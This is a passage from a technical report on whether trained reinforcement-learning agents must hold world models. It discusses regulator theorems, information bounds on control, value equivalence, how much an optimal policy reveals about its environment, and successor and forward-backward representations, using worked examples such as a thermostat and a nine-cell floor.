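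In that case, the memory doesn't need to contain anything about the floor. The facts about the floor stay the same whatever the robot sees while exploring, so storing them each time would waste memory. The robot still needs those facts to act well, but they can be part of the fixed rule that turns its memory and goal into an action. Wentworth's theorem doesn't limit how that rule works.

One can also apply the theorem to the rule by treating the network's weights as M. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes training as extracting information from data and storing it in the weights for later use on new inputs. For an agent trained by reward, X would be its experience during training, the unknowns would include the environment's dynamics, and the later input would be a goal given to it after training. Wentworth expects the theorem to apply to most kinds of network in use, but says that each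 would need a careful choice of what counts as the system, the summary and the two inputs.

### Networks that are neither optimal nor minimal

No realistic training process gives an agent optimal choices or the smallest possible memory, and the theorem requires both.

An agent can be nearly optimal with far less information than the theorem requires. Suppose the price of the coin ticket is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that remembers the exact number of heads gains 0.159 per offer on average. An agent that remembers only whether it saw at least five heads gains 0.151, by treating the chance of heads as 8/11 if it did and 3/11 if it didn't. An agent with no memory of the flips gains 0.125. The agent with one bit makes 95 per cent of the best possible gain with less than a third of the memory needed to store the exact count. If training rewards the average gain and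 memory is scarce, the agent may well learn to store only that one bit.

A test with well-chosen prices would reveal the one-bit agent's weakness, because after five heads the agent would pay 0.7 for a ticket worth 0.545. But the theorem guarantees nothing about such an agent, because Wentworth's proof depends on exact optimality. Richens and colleagues' theorem is more useful for this case because it allows for a stated rate of failure.

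If the agent's memory isn't limited, only half of the proof holds. The agent still needs different memories for different posteriors, but it could get them by storing the whole sequence of flips. An observer could calculate the posterior from that sequence, but it would be odd to call a list of flips a model of the coin. A network with millions of weights may have room to store a lot of such detail.

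The blind navigation agents' memory looked more like a summary, and it recorded detours that were of little use for finding the way less well. This fits the idea that an agent with limited memory keeps what its task requires. But it isn't an example of Wentworth's theorem, because the agents knew their goal from the start and no later input changed it.

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a weaker claim for trained networks. Training data may never be varied enough to satisfy the condition on games, but as training continues, the network should come to store the information that has mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth called this and the commenter's related points basically correct, though neither gave a proof. If the claim is right, an agent trained on a narrow set of rewards will have a model that is accurate only where accuracy helped it earn those rewards.

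The theorem also restricts only what M contains, not its format. The agent could store the number of tails instead of the number of heads, or use ten arbitrary symbols, one for each count. A linear probe could miss the count if it were stored as arbitrary symbols. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything from its summary either, since it could look up its choices in a table, as the bet-taking robot does.

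Wentworth's theorem goes further than the results Harwood describes as behavioural, because it identifies what a particular memory store inside the agent must contain. It assumes this store exists and does not derive the rest of the agent's structure. In the discussion, Wentworth said he found it more promising to ask when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure, not only its input-output behaviour.

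### Models that an observer supplies

A commenter on Harwood's post objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature well without modelling or learning anything. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that includes thermostats. It covers any agent that repeatedly acts on its environment and senses the results, even if the agent can't observe everything. The proof requires both the agent and the environment to be deterministic.

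An observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of acceptable combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The theorem shows that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. In each internal state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set.

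Suppose the acceptable temperatures are 19 to 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater off if the room is at 22 degrees or more and on otherwise. If the heater is on at 19 to 21 degrees, or off at 22 to 25, the temperature will stay within the limits indefinitely. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 to 21 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 22 to 25.

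These beliefs also update consistently. If the room is at 19 to 21 degrees, one step of heating brings it to 20 to 22. If the sensor then reports less than 22, a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at 20 or 21. The thermostat stays on, so the observer attributes to it the vaguer belief that the room is at 19 to 21. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of precision because an agent may forget details it doesn't need. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied.

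The theorem covers so much because some of these models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "beliefs" never change. A detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in is at the other extreme, and the beliefs attributed to the detective should reflect real knowledge of the case. The theorem applies to both, and Virgo and colleagues don't offer a way to separate the trivial part of an interpretation from the rest.

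They also say explicitly that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. In the thermostat example, the observer supplied the fact that the room warms by one degree per step, which nobody could recover from the thermostat's two states. So this kind of interpretation is not evidence that the agent itself has a world model.

### How much information good control requires

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that doesn't require the agent to be optimal. It compares the agent with blind controllers, whose actions are independent of the system's state. Let ΔH be the amount by which the agent reduces the system's entropy, from the initial state S to the final state Z, and let ΔH_blind be the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve. Then

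ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S; R)

I(S; R), the mutual information between the state and the action, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also state the result in reverse, as the minimum information a controller must gather to achieve a given improvement over blind control.

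The lamp is a simple case, close to one that Touchette and Lloyd use. A blind regulator cannot reduce the lamp's entropy, because pressing the switch only swaps on and off. A regulator that always leaves the lamp off reduces the entropy by one bit, so its actions must carry at least one bit of information about the lamp's initial state.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) illustrates the bound with a game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and the player enters one too. If the strings match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, it is the computer's string. A player who sees none of the computer's digits and always enters 11111 lowers the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first digit can lower it to 4.85, and one who sees all five can lower it to zero.

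In this game, a blind player can at best make two of the computer's strings produce the same output, which reduces the entropy by at most one bit, however the computer chooses its string. A player whose output is always 00000 reduces the entropy by five bits, so an observer can conclude that the player had at least four bits of information about the computer's string, without knowing how the player chose. But information doesn't guarantee success. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has five bits of information and does worse than the best blind player.

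The bound concerns information about the state the agent responds to, not about what its actions lead to. The player who copies the computer's string needs to see the string, but may have no record of what the computer does with it. The post suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) develops a version for individual sequences of outputs, replacing entropy with the length of the shortest program that can produce the sequence. The more a regulator shortens that program compared with no regulation, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world have a lot of information in common. The result is probabilistic, so it does not prove that any particular regulator contains a model.

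Touchette and Lloyd's bound also has the same weakness as Conant and Ashby's theorem: it measures success by how predictable the outcome is, whether or not anyone wants that outcome. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a post from 2026, gives the example of an agent that succeeds only if it goes out equipped for the weather. It can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. A blind agent that always stays at home fails every time, but its outcome is perfectly predictable. This makes the blind baseline so high that we can learn nothing from the bound about an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

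The post replaces entropy with a measure of how far the outcomes are from a desired distribution. Staying at home then scores badly, and the new bound shows that the successful agent must have some information about the weather. The author made significant use of AI models for the proofs, so they are worth checking independently.

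## How much of the environment one reward or many can reveal

An agent that knows its reward in advance can ignore anything that doesn't affect that reward. People who doubt that trained agents hold world models therefore argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent a model only where a model helps it earn reward, and that an agent trained to perfection on one reward may need almost no model.

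### The sceptical view

In an online discussion of networks that play Othello, one sceptic imagined a version of the game with a "win" button that the player may press on the first move. The best possible agent presses it and has no use for the rules about flipping discs, so training on wins alone would do nothing to preserve its knowledge of them. The sceptic thought the same of ordinary Othello, because a player who always makes the best move never encounters most positions.

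A similar problem arises without a magic button in cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. A crude policy of pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans works for a range of pole weights, so an observer can't work out the weight from the policy. An observer also learns nothing about how slippery the ice is from the policy of the robot that goes round the edge of the nine-cell floor.

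The sceptic's other example was chess endgame tables, which give perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program needs the rules of chess to compute such a table, but the sceptic argued that the finished table contains no model of the game. This example is weaker than the button because most endgame tables store the outcome of each position rather than the best move, so a program using one still needs the rules to list the positions it could move to. A table of best moves would support the argument better, since a program could play perfectly from it without the rules.

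One critic replied that the argument concerns training until the agent is optimal, and that nobody trains large networks that far. Many settings of a network's weights can also produce the same optimal policy, and some contain a world model while others contain only rules of thumb. The network and the training method determine which of these settings a real training run reaches.

The sceptic conceded that, outside simple problems, most agents will stop short of the optimum and keep traces of their earlier models. If engineers connected a large language model to a robot, for example, further training on the robot's tasks would probably not remove most of what the model knew. A small, fast network trained to copy how the large model controls the robot would be much more likely to lack that knowledge. Anyone planning to check the small network's behaviour by reading out its world model might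 then find the relevant parts missing.

### False models that give the right values

The sceptical argument has a constructive counterpart in the design of model-based agents. In 2020, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argued that an agent with limited capacity should use it to learn a model that is useful for planning, rather than one that predicts every transition correctly. Their principle of value equivalence defines when one model can replace another. A Bellman update takes a provisional value for every state and uses the model to calculate new values from the rewards and the values of the next states. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they yield the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

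Suppose the reward on the nine-cell floor is in C3. Cells A3 and C1 are both two moves away from it, so both have a value of 0.9. Suppose also that a false model has the move east from A2 leading to C1 instead of A3, but is otherwise correct. Both the true and false models give that move a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and all their other values match too. A robot that plans with the false model will therefore reach C3 as quickly as one that plans with the true model.

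If the reward moves to C1, a robot in A2 with the false model never reaches it. The robot goes east, expecting to land on the reward, but lands in A3. According to its model, the quickest way to C1 is now to go back to A2 and east again, so it repeats these two moves forever, although C1 is actually three moves from A2.

One value function is therefore consistent with some false models, and each further value function may rule out more of them. The values for a reward in C1 rule out this false model. Letcher and colleagues treat value equivalence as the main obstacle to recovering dynamics from an agent's values, and use many goals to overcome it.

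### What one optimal policy tells an observer

Value equivalence shows that one reward can leave the dynamics undetermined, but not by how much. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give an exact figure. They consider an environment with n states and m actions and an observer who knows nothing about it, so that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward. On average, the observer gains exactly

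n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. The reward must depend only on the state and must not be the same in every state. The agent may discount later rewards, add them up over a fixed number of steps or maximise their long-run average. (If it looks only one step ahead, the starting state must have some chance of being any of the n states.)

The smallest case, with two states, X and Y, and two actions, *a* and *b*, shows where the number comes from. The agent is rewarded for being in Y. From X, *a* leads to Y with probability p, and *b* does with probability q. Each pair (p, q) is a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. In X, the agent should choose *a* if p is larger and *b* if q is larger. This holds however far ahead it looks, because landing in X means missing one reward and can at most improve the agent's chance of reaching Y a step later.

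The diagonal of the square separates the points where *a* is better from the points where *b* is better. Both halves have the same area, so learning the agent's choice rules out half the possibilities, which gives one bit. The choice in Y gives another bit in the same way. The formula gives the same total, 2 × log₂ 2 = 2 bits.

For larger environments, Harwood and colleagues compare any two policies by swapping the effects of their actions. If the first policy takes *a* in some state and the second takes *b*, the new environment exchanges the effects of *a* and *b* in that state. The second policy now produces the same movements that the first did before the swap, so if the first was optimal then, the second is optimal now. A swap only exchanges some of the transition probabilities, so it leaves the volume of any set of environments unchanged. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal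 in an equal share of the possible environments.

Ties could invalidate this count, because an environment with two optimal policies would belong to two shares. Harwood and colleagues show that the difference between two policies' values is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, which is a particularly smooth kind of function. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, like the diagonal of the square. The difference isn't zero everywhere, because they can construct an environment in which one policy beats the other. Ties therefore take up no volume, and learning the optimal policy narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

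An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free probabilities. An optimal policy for one reward gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. Divided evenly, that would be about a fortieth of a bit per probability. The nine-cell floor has 288 free probabilities, and an optimal policy for one reward gives 18 bits.

The sceptics are therefore right that the optimal policy for one reward contains far less information than the full transition function. But at least in the environments the theorem covers, the policy still contains as much information about the environment as any list of n choices among m actions could.

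How much an optimal policy tells an observer depends on what the observer already knows. The theorem assumes an ignorant observer, who thinks going north from C1 is as likely to lead to A3 as to B1. Most of the 18 bits would correct ideas that nobody who had seen the floor would have. Suppose instead that the observer knows everything except the chance that a move off the ice succeeds. The optimal policy for a reward in C3 then provides no information, because it is the same for every chance above zero. If the reward is in B3, the robot's choice in B1 reveals whether the chance is above or below about 0.3. An observer who thought every chance equally likely would gain 0.88 bits from that choice.

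Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any initial beliefs that would stay the same if someone relabelled the actions. An observer who expects "north" to lead north doesn't have such beliefs, so for that observer n log₂ m is only an upper limit on what the policy reveals on average.

The theorem is also consistent with the win button example. In almost all of the environments it covers, every action has some chance of leading to every state. The agent can't be sure of avoiding any state, so its choice in each one matters. But the win button ends the game, and an optimal agent may do anything in positions it never reaches. The robot that starts in A1 and walks to C3 has to choose well in only four cells, so those choices can give at most eight bits of information.

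The result also does not cover agents that act at random, remember earlier states or fall slightly short of the optimum. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals about its environment, the question that matters most for a trained network.

### When more rewards add nothing

The counting argument also applies to several rewards. In an appendix, Harwood and colleagues show that if an observer divides the possible environments into N groups, finding out which group contains the true one gives at most log₂ N bits on average. With k rewards, the observer learns k optimal policies. Each has mⁿ possibilities, so the lists of k policies divide the environments into at most mⁿᵏ groups. The observer can therefore gain at most k × n log₂ m bits, k times the limit for one reward. In the environment with 20 states, learning even one bit about each of the 1,900 probabilities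 would require at least 41 rewards.

The real gain can be much smaller, as in the two-state environment. This case follows directly from the example above, though Harwood and colleagues do not work it out.

Suppose that action *a* leads from X to Y with probability 0.7 and action *b* does so with probability 0.4. Any reward that depends only on the state and isn't constant must favour either X or Y. The best action in X is *a* if the reward favours Y and *b* if it favours X. An observer who has seen the best action under one such reward can therefore predict it under all the others. Testing a thousand of these rewards shows only that *a* is more likely than *b* to lead to Y, which the first test already showed. The choices would be the same if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01.

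This agent could choose perfectly on a thousand rewards by storing one comparison for each state, so a perfect result would not be strong evidence of a detailed world model.

### Putting a price on an action

A different kind of reward, one that penalizes an action, can reveal the difference between two actions' probabilities of reaching Y. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead and receives 1 for landing in Y, but loses c whenever it takes action *a*. In X it expects 0.7 − c from *a* and 0.4 from *b*, so it should choose *a* as long as the penalty is below 0.3. If the experimenter raises the penalty step by step, the agent switches to *b* at 0.3, which is 0.7 − 0.4.

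The table shows how much an observer learns about the probabilities in X if the observer initially considers every pair of values equally likely. A negative price is a bonus for taking *a*.

| Rewards the experimenter tries | What the choices reveal | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Landing in Y | Which action reaches Y more often | 1.0 |
| Landing in Y, then landing in X | The same | 1.0 |
| Landing in Y, with *a* free and then at 0.3 | Whether the advantage of *a* is negative, below 0.3 or above 0.3 | 1.5 |
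| Landing in Y, at 19 prices from −0.9 to 0.9 | The difference, to within a range of 0.1 | 4.0 |

On its own, the reward with a penalty of 0.3 reveals about 0.8 bits, slightly less than the reward without a penalty. But part of that information is new to the observer, whereas the second reward on states adds none.

The reward change at which the agent switches options shows only the difference between their probabilities. The agent would also switch at 0.3 if the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.2. To find the probabilities themselves, the experimenter needs an option whose result they already know, such as the guaranteed rewards in the earlier bets.

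This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that one-step goals put no limit on any single transition probability. Such goals amount to rewards of 0 or 1 on states, with no reward or penalty for any action. More finely graded rewards on states wouldn't change that conclusion. Suppose that half the time the robot landed in a random cell, whatever action it took. For any reward on states, this would halve each action's expected reward and add the same amount to all of them, so the ranking of the actions would not change. A robot that looks one step ahead would make the same choices on this floor as on the ordinary one, even though nearly all of the transition probabilities would be different.

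A robot that plans several steps ahead can reveal the size of a probability through rewards on states alone, if there are more than two states. For example, an experimenter can place a reward of 1 in B3 and a smaller reward x in A1, with either one ending the attempt. From B1, the robot can step north and collect x at once, or cross the ice towards B3. Crossing is worth 0.878 if moves off the ice succeed with probability 0.8, and 0.818 if they succeed with probability 0.5. The experimenter can therefore raise x until the robot turns north, and infer the probability from the value of x at that point. The experimenter has to know that the step to A1 always succeeds, because it serves as the guaranteed option against which the crossing is compared.

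The number of rewards is thus a poor measure of how demanding a reward-swapping test is. Nine different target cells may never make the robot choose between a risky move and a safe one of similar value, while a single pair of targets with an adjustable reward can measure the risk quite precisely. The extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues also stays within the counting limit. Its roughly 1,300 questions have two possible answers each, so they provide at most about 1,300 bits, and placing 324 probabilities on a scale of eleven steps takes up to about 1,120.

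### Values reveal more than choices

All of these limits apply to an observer who sees only the agent's choices. Many agents also calculate values, and an observer who can read them has much more information. For the nine-cell floor, an optimal policy is a list of nine choices, while a Q-learning table contains 36 numbers, each of which may have many decimal places.

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranged the Bellman equation to show that a single value function, once training has brought it to convergence, encodes a model of the dynamics. Whether an observer can identify the next state from it depends on further conditions, which Adamczyk also explores. Letcher and colleagues worked out how many rewards are enough if the observer knows the agent's exact Q-values, its policy, its discount and the rewards themselves:

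| What the observer knows about each move | Rewards that suffice | On the nine-cell floor |
|---|---|---|
| It has one certain outcome | 1 | 1, if the ice melts |
| It has at most N outcomes, and the observer knows which | N − 1 | 1 |
| It has at most N outcomes, but the observer doesn't know which | 2N − 1 | 3 |
| Nothing | n | 9 |

The first three rows hold for almost all reward functions, but some of the most common ones are exceptions. With a single reward in C3, both B3 and C2 have a value of 1, so a stored value of 0.9 for going south from A3 could mean the move leads to either cell. If every cell had a slightly different reward, no two cells would have the same value, and the stored value would identify the destination. Letcher and colleagues conclude that dense rewards, which vary from state to state, force even a single-goal Q-learner to encode a world model, while sparse rewards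 may not.

A tiny random addition to each cell's reward satisfies the theorem, but the information about destinations may then sit in the sixth decimal place of the values, where a trained network's output is mostly error. Letcher and colleagues also prove a version for inaccurate values. With four actions and a discount of 0.9, it guarantees that every destination can be recovered correctly if the error in the values is less than about a ninth of the smallest gap between the values of two cells. For larger errors, it gives no guarantee. The single-reward result is therefore informative about real networks only when the rewards differ enough to make these gaps large compared with the network's error.

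They have a similar result for deterministic environments whose state consists of d continuous numbers, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm. If the agent follows one policy and has learned how well that policy serves other goals, the policy's values for almost any 2d + 1 goals with bell-shaped rewards determine the environment's dynamics. For an arm with two angles and two speeds, nine goals are enough, even though the arm has infinitely many possible states.

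An observer may know only the optimal value of each state, not of each action. In a 2021 forum discussion, a participant asked whether anyone had defined a good model as one that leads to effective action for a wide range of utility functions. A contributor reported, without giving a proof, that one can compute all the optimal value functions if and only if one knows the environment's dynamics "up to isomorphism". Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, also reports, citing separate work, that a limited subset of the optimal value functions encodes the environment. The paper deals with finite, deterministic environments.

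In a deterministic version of the nine-cell floor, with an ordinary cell in place of the ice, the optimal values for nine rewards reveal which cells connect to which, apart from moves that leave the robot where it is. Each reward gives 1 for reaching a different target cell, which ends the attempt. A cell one move from the target has an optimal value of 1, a cell two moves away has 0.9, and so on. The cells with a value of 1 are therefore exactly those from which the robot can reach the target in one move.

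The map doesn't show which action makes each move. If someone swapped the labels "north" and "south", or gave the robot a fifth action that duplicated one of the first four, all the optimal values would stay the same. "Up to isomorphism" allows for these differences, which don't affect what the agent can achieve.

In an environment with chance, optimal state values can leave more than labels undetermined. Suppose the robot has an extra action that tosses a coin and goes east on heads and west on tails. For any reward on states, the better of east and west is at least as good as the toss, so the extra action never raises an optimal value. An observer who knew the optimal values for every possible reward on states couldn't tell whether the coin was fair, or whether the robot had the extra action at all. The 2021 claim therefore can't hold for every environment with chance, unless "isomorphism"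 is broad enough to ignore such actions. Q-values avoid the problem because they include a value for the coin toss, even though the best policy never needs it.

### The cost of preparing for any reward

The results so far concern agents that are already optimal or know the exact values, and don't cover how much experience that takes. An agent that has to be ready for any reward needs more experience than one that knows its reward from the start, and Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) calculated how much more in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and has to produce a nearly optimal policy for each, without returning to the environment. This resembles the setup in Wentworth's theorem, except that experience is limited instead of memory.

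With n states and m actions, one method can prepare for any reward using a number of exploratory episodes proportional to n²m, apart from factors that depend on episode length and the accuracy required. Provably, no method can do much better in the worst case. For a single reward known in advance, the number of episodes grows roughly in proportion to nm. With 20 states and 5 actions, preparing for any reward takes on the order of 20 times as many episodes as preparing for one.

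The extra factor of n arises because preparing for any reward requires learning more about each action than planning for one. To plan for one reward, an agent needs only one average for each action in each state, the expected value of what comes next. The number of visits needed to estimate that average to a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states. To be ready for any reward, the agent must estimate the whole distribution over next states accurately enough to compute the average for any reward. In the worst case, this takes about n times as many visits.

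On the nine-cell floor the difference would be smaller, because no move has more than two outcomes. Where the robot spends its time would matter more. A robot that trains for a reward in C3 has less and less reason to step onto the ice as its policy improves, and may stop gathering data there long before it has a good estimate of the chance of slipping. Jin and colleagues' method learns how to reach every state that some policy can reach reasonably often, and collects data there. Ordinary training on a single reward does not do this, so even an agent with plenty of memory may know little about the parts of its environment that it had no reason to visit for that reward.

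## How an agent can pass without a model it can simulate

An agent that plans with a transition function has to combine single moves into routes every time it chooses an action. Another agent could avoid that work by storing, for each state, where it tends to end up later. When the reward changes, this second agent can compute new values with one multiplication and act well immediately, but it can't work out what would follow from changing a single move.

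### A table of future visits

Peter Dayan proposed this kind of store, the successor representation, in 1993. It is a table, M, with a row and a column for every state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted, when the agent starts in s and follows its current policy.

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, so that P(s, s′) is the chance that the agent moves from s to s′ when it acts as it usually does. Let r be the list of rewards for being in each state. The values V are then the reward now, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on:

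V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r = Mr

Here γ is the discount, and I is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's current visit. The sum in brackets, M, equals (I − γP)⁻¹ and doesn't contain the reward. An agent that has stored M can therefore recompute its values at once after any change to the reward, as *Reward Bases* points out.

The agent can learn M without storing P. After a move from s to s′, it shifts row s of M part of the way towards one visit to s plus γ times row s′. This is much like the Q-learning update, with visits in place of rewards.

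Consider six states that form two chains. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, while state 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6. State 5 gives a reward of 10 and state 6 gives 1, and either one ends the attempt. With a discount of 0.9, M looks like this:

| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
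| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 1 has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and state 2 has a value of 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so an agent that can choose where to start picks state 1.

The experimenter then swaps the two rewards and places the agent directly in states 5 and 6 so that it learns the new rewards. The table doesn't change. The same multiplication now gives 0.81 for state 1 and 8.1 for state 2, so the agent switches to state 2 without making another trip from either starting state.

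Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same and the links change, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. The experimenter shows the agent this by starting it repeatedly in states 3 and 4. The agent corrects those two rows, and its values for states 3 and 4 become 0.9 and 9, as they should. But it updates a row only when it leaves that state, so rows 1 and 2 are out of date. It still values state 1 at 8.1 and state 2 at 0.81, the reverse of the correct values. A planner would combine the old link from state 1 to state 3 with the new link from state 3 to state 6, and switch to preferring state 2.

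More trips from the starts would correct this. With a step size of one half, one trip from each start brings both values to about 4.5, and state 2 has the higher value only after a second trip.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both kinds of change in mazes. Their agent first learned M by wandering at random. After they repeatedly placed it at a new reward, it took the shortest path there from the starting position on its first test. When they blocked the route with a barrier and let the agent discover it only from the neighbouring cell, the agent still headed for the barrier the next time it set out from the starting position. They found no parameter settings that made it take the detour. For simplicity, they let the agent see the value of each adjacent cell before it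 moved, which amounts to giving it one step of the transition function.

### Showing the change only where it happens

These simulations suggest a more informative way to run the transition-change control. The experimenter first shows the agent the changed moves where they occur, then tests it from further back, so the agent only has to combine the new facts with old ones. If it met the altered environment without warning, it might fail only because it couldn't have known what had changed. The test should start at least two moves from the change, because an agent that looks one move ahead will notice anything right next to it.

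The agent also needs some way to take in what it sees during the demonstration. A network with no memory and frozen weights will fail the test even if those weights hold a perfect model of the old environment. If training continues during the demonstration, the network could pass without combining the new reward with what it knew about the route. It uses the same weights for every state, so an update made in the middle of the route may happen to change its predictions at the start too. Also testing the agent from a start that doesn't lead to the changed reward would help detect this.

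### The same comparison in people

Researchers had traditionally taken good performance after either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning, according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested the two kinds of change separately. In its first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games with six pictures in two chains, arranged like the six states above. They learned which chain led to the larger reward, then saw only the middle and end pictures. In eight games the end rewards had swapped, in eight the links from middle to end had swapped, and in four nothing had changed. Finally, people rated which starting picture they preferred.

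Their preferences moved further towards the better start after the rewards swapped than after the links did. The difference was 2.89 times its standard error (p < 0.01). They also took longer to answer after a change of links. Even so, their preferences moved much more after that change than in games where nothing had changed.

People could produce this result without a successor table if they learn transitions more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study of the same kinds of change, simulates a planner that learns this way, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

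Momennejad and colleagues' second experiment, in which people made choices as they moved through the rooms of a castle, included a condition that distinguishes the two explanations. The links between rooms stayed the same, but a large new reward appeared in an end room, which changed the best choice in the middle room. A planner that is slow only at learning links should adapt well, because only a reward has changed. A successor table should fail, because its predictions from the starting room are based on the old choice in the middle room.

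In the researchers' regression, the odds that people changed their first choice were about 22 times as high after an ordinary reward change as in games where nothing had changed. The odds were about 12 times as high after the new reward that called for a different middle choice, and about 10 times as high after a change of links. The last two did not differ significantly, but both were significantly lower than the first. Momennejad and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only with a mixture of a planner and a successor table.

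### Whether the table counts as a model

An observer who has M can recover P by rearranging the formula to P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. In the six-state table, the observer can do this by eye. Removing the visit to state 1 itself from row 1 leaves 0.9 in column 3 and 0.81 in column 5. This is 0.9 times row 3, so state 1 must lead to state 3.

After the links change, applying the formula to the new row 3 and the old row 1 gives a probability of −0.9 for moving from state 1 to state 6, so no environment fits both rows. Impossible values like this would be a useful sign that an agent stores its long-run predictions separately instead of deriving them from single moves.

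Even a consistent table covers only what the agent usually does. Suppose the robot on the nine-cell floor always goes east from B2. If it starts there, its expected number of discounted visits to B2 is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.22. An observer can work out from this that its wheels spin 20 per cent of the time, but the table contains nothing about going north from B2. If the robot chose its moves at random instead, the table would blend the results of all four directions, and the observer couldn't tell which action led where.

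Russek and colleagues call M "a sort of long-run transition model". Under this report's definition, M is only part of a world model, because the transition function has to cover every action. But they also describe a larger table with a row and a column for every pair of state and action, which would have 36 rows for the nine-cell floor. If the robot has tried every action often enough to fill in this table accurately, an observer who knows the policy can recover the whole transition function from it. The robot then has a complete world model, but it would still get the changed links wrong because it has no procedure for chaining one move to the next.

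The agent's values also depend on how it behaved while learning the table. Suppose the robot learned M while taking the top route from A1 to C3, and the reward then moves to C1. The table predicts no visits to C1 from any cell on that route, so those cells have a value of zero and the robot has no reason to turn round. If it had learned M by wandering at random, the table would predict some visits to C1 from every cell, and more from nearby cells, so the robot could find its way there. An agent with a successor table can therefore fail an ordinary reward-swapping test.

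Russek and colleagues compared several learners on three changes. The last column is the case in which a new reward calls for different choices along the way:

| Learner | New reward | Changed link | New reward, new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free values | fails | fails | fails |
| Stored successor table | passes | fails | fails |
| Table recalculated from single moves under the old policy | passes | passes | fails |
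| Stored table, with enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Full planner | passes | passes | passes |

In replay, the agent stores individual moves and recalls them between choices, correcting the row for each move it recalls. In the third task, Russek and colleagues allowed 10,000 corrections. With too few, the agent passed only the first test. An experimenter who suspects replay can limit the time or computation between showing the change and testing. An agent that passes by replay is still consistent with the idea that passing requires a model, because anyone could calculate the transition probabilities from its stored moves.

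### One table for every reward

A table with a column for every state is too big for most environments. Successor features replace the states with a short list of properties, and the agent stores how much of each property it expects to encounter in future. If a reward is a weighted sum of the properties, the same weighted sum of the stored predictions gives the expected future reward. A robot whose two properties were "on the ice" and "in row C" could respond at once to a new penalty on the ice, but not to a reward in C1 alone, because those properties don't distinguish C1 from the rest of the row.

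Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier developed in 2021, remove the need to choose the properties by hand. They also deal with the dependence on one policy, by training a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z. The agent trains without any reward and learns two functions. The backward function B(s′) describes a state as a list of numbers, and the forward function F(s, a, z) describes the future after taking action a in state s and then following policy z. Training adjusts them until

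F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

matches the discounted visits the agent will make to s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Policy z always takes the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest.

Given a reward r, the agent samples states, multiplies B(s) by the reward r(s) for each one, and averages the results. This average is the z for that reward, and the agent follows the matching policy without planning or further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Touati and Ollivier's theorem that if F and B meet the theorem's conditions exactly, this method gives the optimal values for any bounded reward on states.

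On the nine-cell floor, nine numbers in z would be enough. B could give each cell its own slot, so that z listed the rewards, and F would hold a separate successor table for each policy. With only three numbers, many different rewards would have the same z, and the robot would treat them alike. Experimenters can test for this weakness with pairs of rewards that have nearly the same z but require different routes.

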